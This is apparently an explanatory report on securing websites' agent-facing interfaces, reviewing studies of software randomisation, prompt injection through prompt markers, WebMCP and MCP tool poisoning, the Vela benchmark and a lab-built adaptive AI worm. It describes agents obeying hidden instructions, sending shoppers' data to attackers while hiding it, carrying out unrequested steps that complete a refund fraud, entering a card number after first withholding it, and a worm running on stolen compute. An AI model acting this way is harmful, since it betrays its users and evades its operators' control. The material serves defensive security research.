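Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005), in *Where's the FEEB?*, guessed the key a byte or two at a time. In one version of their attack, they injected a two-byte instruction that jumps back to itself. A wrong guess usually crashes the process, while a right one sends it into an endless loop, and an attacker can tell the two apart remotely. Once they knew some of the key, they could find the rest one byte at a time. A four-byte key takes at most 1,024 guesses if each byte can be tested separately. Some versions of the defence use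 a key as long as the program, so they also designed a worm that needs only 100 key bytes to get started. They could recover enough of the key to infect a server in about six minutes.

Changing the key is much more useful here, because the attacker has to start again before collecting all the pieces. The table applies Evans and colleagues' formula for this effect to a four-byte key, using the rate of about 150 guesses a second from the Apache experiment.

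| Guesses allowed before the key changes | Average guesses needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 514 | 3 seconds |
| 100 | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| 25 | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| 15 | 47 million | 3.6 days |
| 4 | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Changing the key after every 100 guesses makes the attack take about 200 times as long, but it still takes only 12 minutes, and Evans and colleagues call that rate of change ineffective. They report that a system that replaced its keys every tenth of a second, or about every 15 guesses at the same guessing speed, ran 14% slower than an unprotected one.

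They compare defences that keep changing with defences that randomise only once. Their wider conclusion is that continual change helps against fewer attacks than people expect.

| How the attacker gets past the randomisation | Benefit of changing it repeatedly |
|---|---|
| Uses a flaw that doesn't depend on what the defence randomises | None |
| Tricks the program into applying the secret transformation to the attacker's own input | None |
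| Guesses the whole secret, or finds an attack that works for many possible secrets | At most doubles the time |
| Gets the server to reveal the secret, then attacks | Some, if the change comes between the two steps |
| Collects the secret piece by piece | Potentially large |

The first row matters most for websites. SQL injection, for example, works the same way wherever the server keeps its code in memory. Defenders can randomise at a higher level instead. Evans and colleagues cite a scheme that adds a random secret to the site's own SQL commands, so an injected command without the secret fails. Each kind of randomisation protects only against attacks that depend on the detail it changes, so this scheme stops SQL injection but not a buffer overflow.

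### Attacks that read the layout first

Guessing has become less important because attackers can often make a program reveal its layout. Basic address randomisation shifts everything in a region by the same amount, so an attacker can work out the rest from a single leaked code address. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) call this "a poor man's diversity" and favour a compiler that scatters harmless instructions through each copy of a program, so that the pieces of code between them move by different amounts. This slowed programs by 1% to 5%, and in tests two published tools for generating attacks failed against the altered programs.

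However finely the defender shuffles the code, an attacker can still read it if the program has a flaw that leaks memory repeatedly. In a survey, Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014) describe an attack that does this, called just-in-time code reuse. It reads one page of the running program's code, follows the references there to other pages, and collects useful fragments as it goes. A small compiler inside the attack then assembles those fragments into an exploit for that particular copy of the program.

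According to the survey, adjusting an attack to each variant is usually impractical, because the attacker would have to repeat the work every time. Just-in-time code reuse is an exception, because a program does the repeated work. The attacker builds the tool once and can then adapt to each new target with little effort, much as an attacker with a capable AI agent can. The defence still has value, because the attacker now has to find a second flaw, one that leaks memory, as well as the one that gives control.

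N-variant systems are designed to work without depending on a secret. They give two or more versions of a server the same input and compare their behaviour. Evans and colleagues describe a pair in which one version uses only addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1. If an attack injects a complete address, that address can be valid in at most one version, so the two behave differently and the system detects the attack, even if the attacker knows everything about both versions.

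Running both versions takes at least twice the computing for each request, though servers that spend most of their time waiting for disks or networks slow down less. The versions also have to stay synchronized, which is difficult for programs that do several things at once. SQL injection again gets through, because both versions pass the same malicious command to the database and the monitor detects no difference.

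### Randomised web pages

Web researchers have applied the same idea to the code of pages. Each field in a web form has a hidden name, such as "username" or "message". The server uses these names to sort the answers, and spam bots use them too. In *NOMAD*, Vikram, Yang and Gu (2013) built a system that replaces the names with random-looking text for each visitor's session and converts them back when the form returns. Human visitors don't notice the change because browsers don't display the names.

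The researchers tested NOMAD on four popular packages for forums, blogs and social networks, including phpBB, the forum software that the Santy worm attacked. They used five commercial spam bots, among them XRumer, which could solve some CAPTCHAs and adapt to unfamiliar forums. The bots could post freely without NOMAD, but with it they all failed on every package they were built to attack. Protected pages took about 14% longer to load on average, and at worst about 0.2 seconds longer.

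Vikram and colleagues then wrote a bot to defeat their own defence. It ignored the hidden names, used the visible labels beside the fields and their positions on the page, and filled in a phpBB login form. To stop it, they replaced the labels with pictures of text and added decoy fields, some invisible and others with a notice telling people not to fill them in. These changes stopped the new bot, but protected pages took 1.37 seconds longer to load. The pages also became harder for blind visitors to use, as the researchers acknowledge, because a screen reader needs the label as text. Google advises developers building agent-friendly sites to do the opposite and tie a text label to every field.

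The Register (2014) described ShapeShifter, a commercial appliance that constantly rewrote a website's code so that malicious software had no fixed elements to target. A network company such as Cloudflare could do the same for many sites at once. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. But those sites would all depend on one randomiser, so a way around it on one site would probably work on the others.

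In *WebRanz*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2016) randomised much more of the page, including some web addresses and the identifiers and style names that scripts use to find buttons. They tested eight bots from open-source projects, aimed at sites such as Amazon, Yelp and Twitter, on original and randomised pages. All eight worked on the originals and failed on the randomised versions. Four couldn't find even the first element they needed. The most successful, a bot that adds discounted computers to a Lenovo shopping cart, completed four of its eight steps.

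WebRanz added little delay. Randomising a page took the server about a quarter of a second, and browsers took 1.4% longer to display the result. The drawback for users came from its main purpose, which was to get advertisements past ad blockers. It worked well on 221 home pages, so people who had chosen not to see advertisements saw them anyway. The same randomisation that breaks unwanted bots also breaks tools that visitors want, such as an AI agent that orders coffee for someone.

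WebRanz also has a technical weakness that resembles the second row of Evans and colleagues' classification. A page's own scripts still look for elements by their original names, so WebRanz has to send the browser an encrypted table and code to translate them. A bot running inside the page can use that code to find the "Add to cart" button by its original name. Wang and colleagues argued that this would be too slow for ad blockers, which would have to test an enormous list of rules on every page. That argument applies much less to a shopping bot, which needs only a handful of elements.

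### Agents that read for meaning

Wang and colleagues conceded that WebRanz couldn't stop a bot that used only general rules, but in their experience no real bot worked that way. AI agents now work that way. An agent can find the "Add to cart" button by the words on it, which stay the same when the button's hidden identifier changes. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026) likewise contrasts older scraping tools, which depend on fixed features of a page's code, with agents, which can adapt when the page changes.

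Ni and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion: renaming variables and functions, a change much like NOMAD's, made almost no difference to their agent. The experiment did not test a current agent against NOMAD or WebRanz itself. But the bot that beat NOMAD in 2013 did so by reading labels, without a language model, and a modern agent would probably do at least as well.

Defences built for agents therefore interfere with a page's meaning as well as its structure. *WebCloak* describes a system with two layers. One randomises the page's structure and restores the visible content in the browser by unusual methods that a model can't easily use. The other adds clues that mislead a model without changing how the page looks to people. The system cut the share of target content that leading scraping agents collected from 88.7% to zero. Brach, Petrik and colleagues also combine scrambled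 content with prompts aimed at the scraper's model.

*Out of Sight* (2026) describes CAPE, a defence that targets a later step. Agents that gather a lot of text usually compress it into shorter notes before using it, and CAPE interferes with that compression. It reduced accuracy by 59.7% in tests with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. That makes stolen text much less useful, but an attacker who only needs to find and press a button may not need to compress anything.

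These results show that a site can still make itself very hard for some agents to read. But they concern copying content, which is a narrower problem than attacks on a site's software or its customers' accounts. An agent that works from screenshots may also be harder to fool, because it sees roughly what a person sees.

Misleading text works as a defence only while agents are easy to mislead. AI developers are trying to make agents ignore instructions and false clues planted in web pages, because the same weakness lets criminals take control of the agents. Each improvement would weaken this defence while making shoppers safer. A shop that wants to sell to agents can't use misleading text on its product pages, because it would confuse legitimate agents too.

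### Randomised prompts

Prompt injection is the attack agents most need a new defence against, and here too researchers have tried hiding something from the attacker. An agent's developer often combines trusted instructions and outside text in one prompt, with markers showing where the outside text begins and ends. An attacker who knows the markers can write a fake end marker, and the model may then treat whatever follows it as part of the developer's instructions.

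*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which changes how the prompt is put together from one request to the next, in particular by picking the markers at random from a prepared pool. Like the scheme that adds a secret to SQL commands, it forces an attacker to imitate a boundary without knowing what it looks like.

Sovarel and colleagues exploited a secret that an attacker could learn and reuse, and a fixed pool has the same weakness. An attacker who tricks the agent into repeating its markers can save them for a later request. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) generates a new pair of markers for each request, so a leaked pair is useless afterwards. Dorzhiev and Liu tried 16 attacks on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and repeated tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One attack extracted reusable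 markers from the fixed pool in 46.7% of attempts, which fell to zero with fresh markers. Another, which disguised its words by swapping letters for numbers and added a note of urgency, succeeded 88% of the time against the fixed pool and 38% against fresh markers.

The remaining 38% is important because the attacker no longer needs to know the markers. The model sometimes follows the text even when the boundary is intact. Unlike a database, which can reject every command that lacks the secret, a language model only tends to follow the boundary its markers set, and sufficiently persuasive text can overcome that tendency.

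A 38% success rate is also worse than it sounds, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. A poisoned review on a coffee shop's page gets a new attempt whenever another shopper's agent reads it. The shop can't install this defence for its visitors, because the agent's developer controls the markers. That developer's choice affects every site its agents visit.

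### A fixed interface with varied software behind it

These experiments suggest a compromise in which sites keep a stable public interface, so that any agent can use it, and vary the software that carries out the requests. The Air Force workshop similarly advised combining common software with artificial diversity. In the coffee example, every shop would still offer create_cart with the same inputs, but each server handling the call would arrange its memory differently, and some might run separately compiled variants.

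The main attraction of artificial diversity is that a developer can fix a flaw once and generate new variants from the corrected source code, instead of repairing each variant separately. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz proposed that app stores generate variants automatically and give each customer a slightly different copy. They cut the time to produce a variant of the Firefox browser from 101 minutes to 25 by reusing work that doesn't change between copies. A large e-commerce platform could do something similar with its own servers, without shop owners needing to know about it.

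None of these experiments used an agent-facing interface, but the way each attack works indicates which ones the compromise would stop.

| Attack | What the attacker relies on | Does varying the software behind the interface help? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption on the server | Addresses and other internal details | Yes, unless the server leaks them |
| SQL injection | The site treating input as a database command | Only if the variation extends to the commands |
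| Broken authorisation | The site accepting a request that it should refuse | No |
| Stolen access token | The site trusting whoever holds the token | No |
| Prompt injection | The agent's model obeying hidden text | No |

Memory corruption is a danger for websites even though most site code is in languages that prevent it, because the programs that run that code are often written in C. The public PHP2Shell exploit that Luitjes examined had to match details of the server running the site, so varying those details makes such an attack less reliable. Variation would not protect a faulty WebMCP script, because browsers download the script in readable form and every variant would contain the same flaw in its logic. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz built a tool that diversifies the machine code browsers produce from JavaScript, and the diversified code ran 3.5 times slower on average in one set of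 tests. The tool protects the browser against some attacks on its memory, but it doesn't change what the script does.

Broken authorisation is the clearest case in which these defences fail. Suppose a shop's update_checkout tool accepts any cart number without checking whose cart it is. An attacker could enter a stranger's cart number and send that person's coffee to a new address. The request follows the published format and doesn't depend on knowing a memory address. Every variant handles it in the same wrong way, because automatic diversity deliberately preserves what the program does. An N-variant monitor would therefore receive two identical answers and raise no alarm.

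Separately written implementations might not all contain that mistake. But Larsen, Homescu and colleagues note that writing a program several times costs too much outside fields such as aerospace. AI could make the extra versions cheap, though models tend to repeat their errors from one version to the next, and every version would still need its own fix. It would be simpler to write one careful check of who owns the cart and use it everywhere.

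Sites could instead vary the public interface by renaming create_cart in each session. Simple scripts would break, but honest and hostile agents alike could still find the tool by its description. Reading a short list of tools should cost a hostile agent far less than the $5 per site in the worked example. The change would bring back a little of the old accidental friction, but it would also create extra work for every legitimate agent on every visit. A rate limit or a required credential slows abuse more predictably, and the site owner can decide which operations it applies to.

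## Laboratory tests of websites' interfaces for agents

Varying the software behind a tool doesn't protect a shop whose `update_checkout` tool accepts another customer's cart number. An agent-facing interface might expose such a flaw unchanged, block access to it, or make it easier to exploit. Researchers can test which happens by giving the same flawed application both ordinary pages and agent tools, then trying the same attack through each.

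*The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Vela, a benchmark for this purpose. It contains 44 known vulnerabilities from twelve families of web application. Eleven are in WordPress plugins, five in the shop software PrestaShop, and some of the rest in applications deliberately built with flaws for security training. The attacker is a user who already knows how to exploit the vulnerability.

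The attacker tries each attack in three ways: using the application's ordinary web interface, running a script that calls the agent-facing tools directly, and giving the job to an AI agent that can reach the application only through those tools. Every attempt starts from the same account and data, so any difference in results between the first two comes from the interface, and any difference between the last two comes from the agent. An automatic check then tests for the harm itself, such as a changed balance or a leaked record, because an agent may report a success that never happened.

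The tools' designers worked from documentation and normal use, without seeing the vulnerability reports, and froze their designs before the attacks began. If they had known about the flaws, they might have left out the operations the attacks needed.

### Three designs for the same applications

The benchmark compares three ways of building the tools. The first provides one tool for each endpoint (a server address that accepts a particular kind of request) and keeps the endpoint's original inputs. The second provides one tool for each workflow, such as returning an item, with limited inputs. The third provides a single tool that accepts a request in ordinary language. A language model on the server matches the request to one of a fixed list of operations, fills in the inputs, and discards any text that doesn't fit.

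| Design | Flaws the agent could still exploit | Legitimate workflows supported | Legitimate attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool per endpoint | 42 of 44 | 46 of 50 | 89% |
| One tool per workflow | 40 of 44 | 42 of 50 | 82% |
| One natural-language query tool | 17 of 44 | 23 of 50 | 41% |

The query tool stopped far more attacks than the others, but it supported only half as many workflows as the endpoint design, and any site can prevent attacks by offering fewer functions.

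To allow for this, Yang and colleagues looked at the 21 workflows that all three designs supported. Seventeen of the flaws were in those workflows. The agent exploited 16 of them through the endpoint tools, 15 through the workflow tools and 9 through the query tool. The query tool therefore gave some protection even when it supported the same workflows as the others. Of the eight attacks that failed through the query tool, six failed because the server's model found the right operation but dropped the attacker's input, and two failed because the agent didn't carry out an attack that a script could complete.

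Seventeen cases are too few to say much about a difference of one, though a difference of seven is harder to dismiss. The result also depends on how this server-side model filled in the inputs. The restriction on inputs seems to have helped, and it doesn't require natural language. If a quantity field accepts only whole numbers, an attacker can't use it to send a database command, whichever design the site chooses. The same restriction wouldn't protect the shop with the faulty update_checkout, because a stranger's cart number would still be a valid input.

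With the workflow tools, the agent could exploit 17 of the 18 flaws that require an exact malicious input, 14 of the 15 that break a rule about permissions or business procedure, and 9 of the 11 that involve files or other protected resources. It failed in the other four cases because the tools lacked an operation or input that the attack needed. The site's owner could remove this accidental protection by adding a feature.

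### The agents made little difference

Yang and colleagues tested three commercial agents with the workflow tools. Claude Code and Codex each exploited 40 flaws, and Grok Build exploited 38. Grok Build missed two because it made malformed calls or gave up partway through a long procedure. It also completed the fewest legitimate tasks, succeeding in 76% of attempts, so it probably scored slightly better on security because it was less reliable.

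Refusals didn't prevent any flaw from being exploited, even when the attacker openly stated the malicious goal. But the test was lenient towards the attacker. The agents ran with their default instructions, the test software approved every tool call, and a flaw counted as exploitable if any of at least five attempts succeeded. An agent that refused four times out of five would have scored the same as one that never refused. That scoring seems reasonable if the attacker can ask again, but a provider that suspended accounts after a refusal might prevent some of these attacks.

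In one case, the agent carried out a necessary step that the attacker hadn't asked for. A training application has a flaw that lets customers collect a refund without sending the item back. The attacker asked the agent only to submit the return, which has no effect unless the customer has already opened one. The agent looked up the order, opened a return and submitted it, and the application credited the refund. When the researchers repeated only the submission, the balance didn't change.

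All three calls were ordinary operations, so a filter that examined them one at a time would probably have allowed them. The application needed to check that the item had arrived before paying. This sequence occurred in only one of the 44 cases, but it shows how an agent can reduce the work of adapting an attack to a particular site. The attacker didn't have to learn this shop's returns procedure, because the agent worked it out.

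### What Vela leaves open

All 44 flaws in Vela can be exploited through the ordinary web interface, because Yang and colleagues excluded any that couldn't. An agent-facing interface could therefore only appear as safe as the ordinary site or safer, and the benchmark can't detect new flaws that such an interface adds. It also didn't compare how much effort it takes to exploit a flaw through each interface.

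For the same reason, the query tool would do little to protect a real shop, despite its low score. An attacker it blocks can go back to the shop's pages, where every one of the attacks still works. A narrow interface protects the shop's software only if the shop closes the wider one. A narrow interface could be more useful when the user is honest and someone else has taken control of the agent, provided the agent can use only the tools. Vela doesn't cover that situation.

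Yang and colleagues also built the interfaces themselves, and they warn that the 91% figure for the workflow design is not an estimate for deployed services. A company like Shopify may check permissions more carefully than the applications in the benchmark do. The researchers chose many of those applications because they were known to be faulty.

The largest gap is that these tests don't show whether one attack carries over to many sites, which is the central question. Each of Vela's attacks targets its own application, and the researchers adapted the requests to each interface in advance. A direct test would send the same attacker, with a fixed budget, against a group of sites with ordinary pages and a matching group with a standard interface, and record the cost of each additional success. Within the second group, some sites would run shared code and others would have separate implementations.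 As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Attacks that carry over between models, tasks and agents

Related experiments have tested whether indirect prompt injections that work in one setting also work in another, but not whether they carry over between sites. The largest was a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents by hiding instructions in emails, code, web pages and other material that the agents read. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hid this from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

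Some strategies worked against several families of model and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which ranged from online shopping to software development, so these attacks did not depend on the details of one task. The participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, so the results may overstate how well unchanged attacks work on other models.

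*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often an injection that works on one model also works on others. When an injection took control of GPT-5 on a task, it also took control of other models in 82.5% of cases on average. For injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, which was much easier to fool in this test, the figure was 39.1%. Part of the gap is expected, because text that can fool the hardest target will probably fool easier ones. Still, an attacker could develop an injection against the model that is hardest to fool and expect it to work on many of the agents that visit a page.

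It is less clear whether the same text would work on different sites. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) used an automatic search to find text that would make an agent perform a chosen action. The researchers tested the attack on five websites, with 200 different user requests for each. It succeeded at least 83% of the time on every site, so an attacker wouldn't need to know what the user had asked for. But the researchers ran a separate search for each site and did not test the resulting text on the others.

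Agent software itself does little to block instructions hidden in MCP tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) traces three pieces of text that a malicious server controls: a tool's description, its input descriptions, and its responses. The frameworks studied pass all three to the model word for word, without checks. Two agents from different companies can therefore give their models the same poisoned description, and the main remaining difference between the agents is the models they use.

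### Malicious tools on an honest site

WebMCP gives attackers another way to reach the agent, because scripts on a page can add and remove tools while the agent is working. Shops often load scripts from advertising networks and other outside companies. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker had taken over one of these scripts and tested two attacks. In the first, the script gave its own tool the name of a real one, so that the agent called the attacker's version. In the second, the script left the real tools alone and added another whose description presented it as a required step.

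The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including checking out at an online shop and updating a computer's graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the tool sent data to the attacker's server. The figures below are averages across the three models.

| What the malicious script did | Attack succeeded | Agent completed the user's task |
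|---|---|---|
| Replaced a real tool | 94% | 18% |
| Registered a real tool's name before the site did | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool that its description presented as compulsory | 59% | 81% |
| Hid that instruction in a 1,203-word description | 36% | 85% |
| Combined a misleading description with other techniques | 61% | 85% |

The attacks that worked less often may be more dangerous because they are harder to notice. A shopper will probably realize something is wrong if the agent never completes the order, but if the coffee arrives as expected, they have little reason to suspect that the agent also sent their details to someone else. Lee and colleagues add that the replacement attacks could become just as hard to notice if the fake tool returned a convincing success message.

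The newer models resisted persuasion better than the older ones, but they were little better at resisting replacement. Misleading descriptions succeeded 74% of the time against two older models and 59% of the time against three newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the very long description in all 40 runs, while the same attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 72% of the time. Replacement attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time against both generations. A model can't detect the switch by reading more carefully if the fake tool looks just like the real one.

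These percentages are only a rough guide, because small changes in the set-up had large effects. In one test, a malicious tool that differed from the others only in claiming to be read-only succeeded 87% of the time. In another version, a tool with a different name making the same claim succeeded 6% of the time, averaged over four tasks. The timing results are also hard to reconcile. In a separate experiment, replacing a tool always worked before the agent started and never worked after the agent had read the list of tools. But in the main test, the replacement happened after the session began and worked 94% of the time.

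Two simple defences stopped the attacker from receiving any data in the tests. One tied each tool name to the source that had registered it and rejected tools with the same name from other sources. The other restricted the information the agent could pass to tools from outside companies. The agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, so the defences worked without making the models harder to fool.

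Defenses that check where a tool came from may be harder to build into a browser than the results suggest. Browsers normally treat a script that a page loads from an advertising company as part of that page, so checking the page's address wouldn't distinguish the attacker's tool from the shop's. The browser would need to track which script registered each tool. Lee and colleagues simulated this check in their own software and used a polyfill in place of Chrome's built-in WebMCP.

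Malicious scripts were dangerous before WebMCP, as the Samy worm showed. The new danger is that an agent may give a malicious script information that was never on the page, such as details from the user's email. Standard tools could also make the attack easier to spread. An advertising script may run on thousands of shops, and if they all have a tool named create_cart, an attacker who controls the script can replace the tool everywhere with the same code. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, but it is probably the most plausible way for a standard agent interface to remove almost all the work of adapting an attack to each site.

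### How much the agent's own software matters

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that reads pages for the model, keeps track of the task and turns the model's decisions into clicks. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined six open-source harnesses with seven models and tested them on 505 attack tasks. In 160 tasks, the user asked for something harmful. The other 345 used pages with hidden instructions or misleading elements, such as fake download prompts.

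An attack can fail because the agent is too clumsy to press the dangerous button, not because the agent is secure. The researchers therefore gave each agent a harmless version of every task, such as a download the user wanted. If an agent failed both versions, they excluded the result.

Attacks succeeded 33% of the time overall. The rate ranged from 20% to 42% across harnesses and from 23% to 42% across models, so the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 16% of the time in the harness Agent-E and 57% in Skyvern 2.0. Attacks succeeded less often against two commercial agents, at 15% and 17%, than against any of the open-source harnesses on average.

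More capable agents were not always more secure. Skyvern 2.0 could handle 85% of the tasks but resisted only 58% of attacks, while Agent-E could handle 61% and resisted 80%. Someone choosing an agent by how often it finishes an order might pick the less secure one.

Agent-E's main advantage was that it extracted the parts of a page relevant to the task, so less of the attacker's text reached the model. But one part of the system summarised the page and another made plans from the summary, so an attacker's instruction could pass from the first to the second as if it were part of the task. When Wu and colleagues also gave the planning component the user's original request, it stopped 44% of the remaining web attacks, up from 19%. This change takes little effort, and an agent's developer could make it once to cover every site the agent visits.

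Some pages caused harm without any hidden instructions. One form for choosing courses included a field for a credit card number, and agents filled it in because it seemed to be part of the form. Agents using the SeeAct harness were misled by pages like this as often as by pages with explicit injected commands. In another test, an agent working on a job application recognised a credit card field as risky and left it blank. It then failed to notice that its application had gone through, kept retrying, and eventually entered the number.

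A standard tool with a fixed list of inputs could prevent the second failure, since a clear success message would signal the agent to stop. It would do less to prevent the first, because a dishonest site can request a card number through a tool as easily as through a form.

Yang and colleagues found hardly any difference between agents, but this is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result. In Vela, the user is the attacker and the flaw is in the site, so an agent that follows instructions will complete the attack. In most of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the user is honest and a secure agent has to notice that a page is misleading. A good harness can therefore protect shoppers from malicious pages without doing much to stop a malicious shopper from exploiting a flaw in a shop's site.

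### MCP compared with direct function calls

An older study, *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), compared two ways of connecting a model to its tools, using seven models and 3,250 attack scenarios set in finance and healthcare. With function calling, a developer gives the model a list of functions, and the developer's own program runs whichever one the model chooses. With MCP, a separate server describes the tools and runs them.

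| Target of the attack | Success with function calling | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The software around the model | 88% | 57% |
| The model itself | 59% | 68% |
| All attacks | 73.5% | 62.6% |

The pattern is plausible because running the tools on a separate server gives an attacker fewer ways to interfere with the agent's own program, while the extra text that MCP passes to the model provides more places to hide instructions. In the Air Force workshop's terms, MCP seems to have reduced technology attacks and increased trust attacks. The increase is the more worrying result for an agent-friendly web because varied code does little to stop trust attacks.

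The exact figures are less reliable, because the paper reports success rates for simple attacks of 56% with function calling and 60% with MCP in one place, but 45.3% and 38.7% in another, which reverses the order. Many scenarios also assume that the attacker can already intercept messages or alter the list of tools, which is a large part of the work in a real attack. When the researchers linked several attacks, the longest chains succeeded 91% to 96% of the time under both arrangements, and MCP's advantage nearly disappeared.

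None of these scenarios compared tools with a website's pages. A shop owner deciding whether to offer MCP can't conclude that it would make the shop 11 percentage points safer, because MCP would replace agents' use of the shop's pages rather than function calling.

### What the interfaces save

The benefits are easier to measure, and Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) made the most useful comparison in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*. They set up four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents the same 91 tasks through different interfaces. The tasks included finding the cheapest version of a product, filling a cart and checking out. One group of agents used the shops' ordinary pages. Another searched an index of text from those pages and had separate functions for buying. The rest used MCP servers or NLWeb. The table gives averages for four models.

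| How the agent used the shops | Tasks completed exactly | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| Search index | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

Agents that didn't have to use the pages were about five times faster and much cheaper, but only moderately more successful. Those using the search index did best overall, and they could find products without any new interface from the shops. Whether MCP tools helped at checkout depended on the model. GPT-5 completed 67% of the cart and checkout tasks through pages and 93% through MCP, whereas the older GPT-4.1 completed all of them through pages and 73% through MCP.

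The costs in this experiment were far below the earlier estimate of $40 for a 20-step task. The agents that used pages took about 23 steps per task, and a task cost 32 cents with GPT-4.1, the model in that estimate. These agents read the accessibility tree instead of a page's full code. Their costs included the full price for resending text the model had already processed, so the discounts many providers offer for repeated text would lower them further.

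These results suggest how much the accidental friction of ordinary pages adds to an attacker's costs. Using pages instead of NLWeb added 42 cents to the average task, which often involved all four shops. An attacker looking for mistakes would have to explore more than a shopper does, and Carlini and colleagues spent about $3 operating a single bank's pages with a 2025 model. But if simple abuse takes about as much reading as shopping, differences between pages add only cents to the cost of each site. Even spam that earned $3 per site could then be profitable without a standard interface.

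The comparison between MCP and NLWeb comes closest to testing standardisation itself. Each shop's MCP server had its own function names and returned results in its own format, while the NLWeb shops all used one format. Agents completed almost the same share of tasks with both, but NLWeb needed about half the tokens and cost 17 cents less. NLWeb also let agents ask for products in ordinary language, so the saving can't all be credited to the shared format. Differences between the four shops' formats evidently didn't stop the agents and at most made the work somewhat more expensive, and the same would probably be true for an attacker's agent.

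Tools don't always save money. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on WebArena with and without tools. When agents could use programming interfaces that people had built for the sites, all five models improved, and GPT-5's success rate rose from 36.5% to 49.9%. But these agents had an average of 437 tools per site, and their token costs increased sharply. Costs fell in the experiment with the MCP shops, probably because those shops had far fewer functions. Shopify's list of seventeen is much closer in size to theirs.

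Tools written by language models gave mixed results. They generally helped models weaker than the one that wrote them, but often made no difference to stronger models or made them perform worse. The software that runs the agent, called a harness, also mattered a great deal. In a different harness, GPT-5 completed 52.9% of tasks with no tools, more than it completed with hundreds of human-built tools in the first harness. Lou and colleagues describe WebMCP but did not test it, so these results don't show how well it works on real shops.

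Two studies compared MCP with typed commands, which software developers' agents often use instead. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026), the small model Qwen3-14B made 57.1 model calls per simulated household task with MCP and 46.9 with commands. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested five models in seven harnesses on one software task. The cost of using MCP relative to commands varied too much between runs to support a conclusion, but changing the harness altered the cost by a factor of between 5 and 28. Neither experiment involved web pages, so they provide little evidence about shops, but they suggest that a standard interface is not automatically the cheapest way for an agent to work.

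The second of these studies also found that only six of 21 runs with MCP tools attached used those tools exclusively. If agents on the web behave similarly, a shop that offers a small, restricted set of tools can't assume that agents will stick to them. Even an honest agent may go back to clicking through the pages when a tool doesn't do what it needs, so the pages need the same checks as the tools.

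## Laboratory tests of worms that use or infect AI agents

The interface tests ended once an attack reached a single victim. Researchers have also built worms in the laboratory to test how AI changes an attack's ability to spread from victim to victim. "AI worm" can mean a program that uses a language model to break into ordinary computers, or a piece of text that gets an AI agent to pass it on to other agents. The program has to cope with differences in the software it attacks, and the text has to cope with differences in how agents react to it.

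### A program that writes a new attack for each machine

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around a 2025 open-weight model that fits on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). For each machine it reached, the worm examined its running software, used the model to guess at a weakness, and generated an attack to exploit it. If the attack failed, the worm either tried another approach or moved on and came back later.

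The researchers designed the worm to run on stolen computing power. On a machine with a suitable GPU, it could install its own copy of the model. Copies of the worm on weaker devices, such as cameras, queried a model running elsewhere. An AI company therefore could not stop the worm by closing an account.

The team released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that represented a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. The machines ran many versions of Linux and Windows, and the researchers had given each at least one flaw. Some flaws were listed in the public CVE catalogue, while others were general weaknesses, such as default passwords or a database that accepted injected commands. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without directing the worm after its release.

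| Stage | Average per run | Success rate of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the machine's flaw | 31.3 | 82% |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 44% |
| Started a working copy on the machine | 20.4 | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 of the 31.3 flaws identified. Their figure for copies, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

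The result matters for heterogeneity because the worm spread between machines that had little in common. The researchers list the Windows flaw that WannaCry used on only one server, so a worm that carried only that exploit would have taken over that server and stopped. The University of Toronto explains in its account of the work that older worms follow a fixed script and fail when they meet a defence the script doesn't cover. This worm kept spreading, through as many as seven generations of copies. In terms of the model of a divided population, it crossed between groups that should have been safe from one another.

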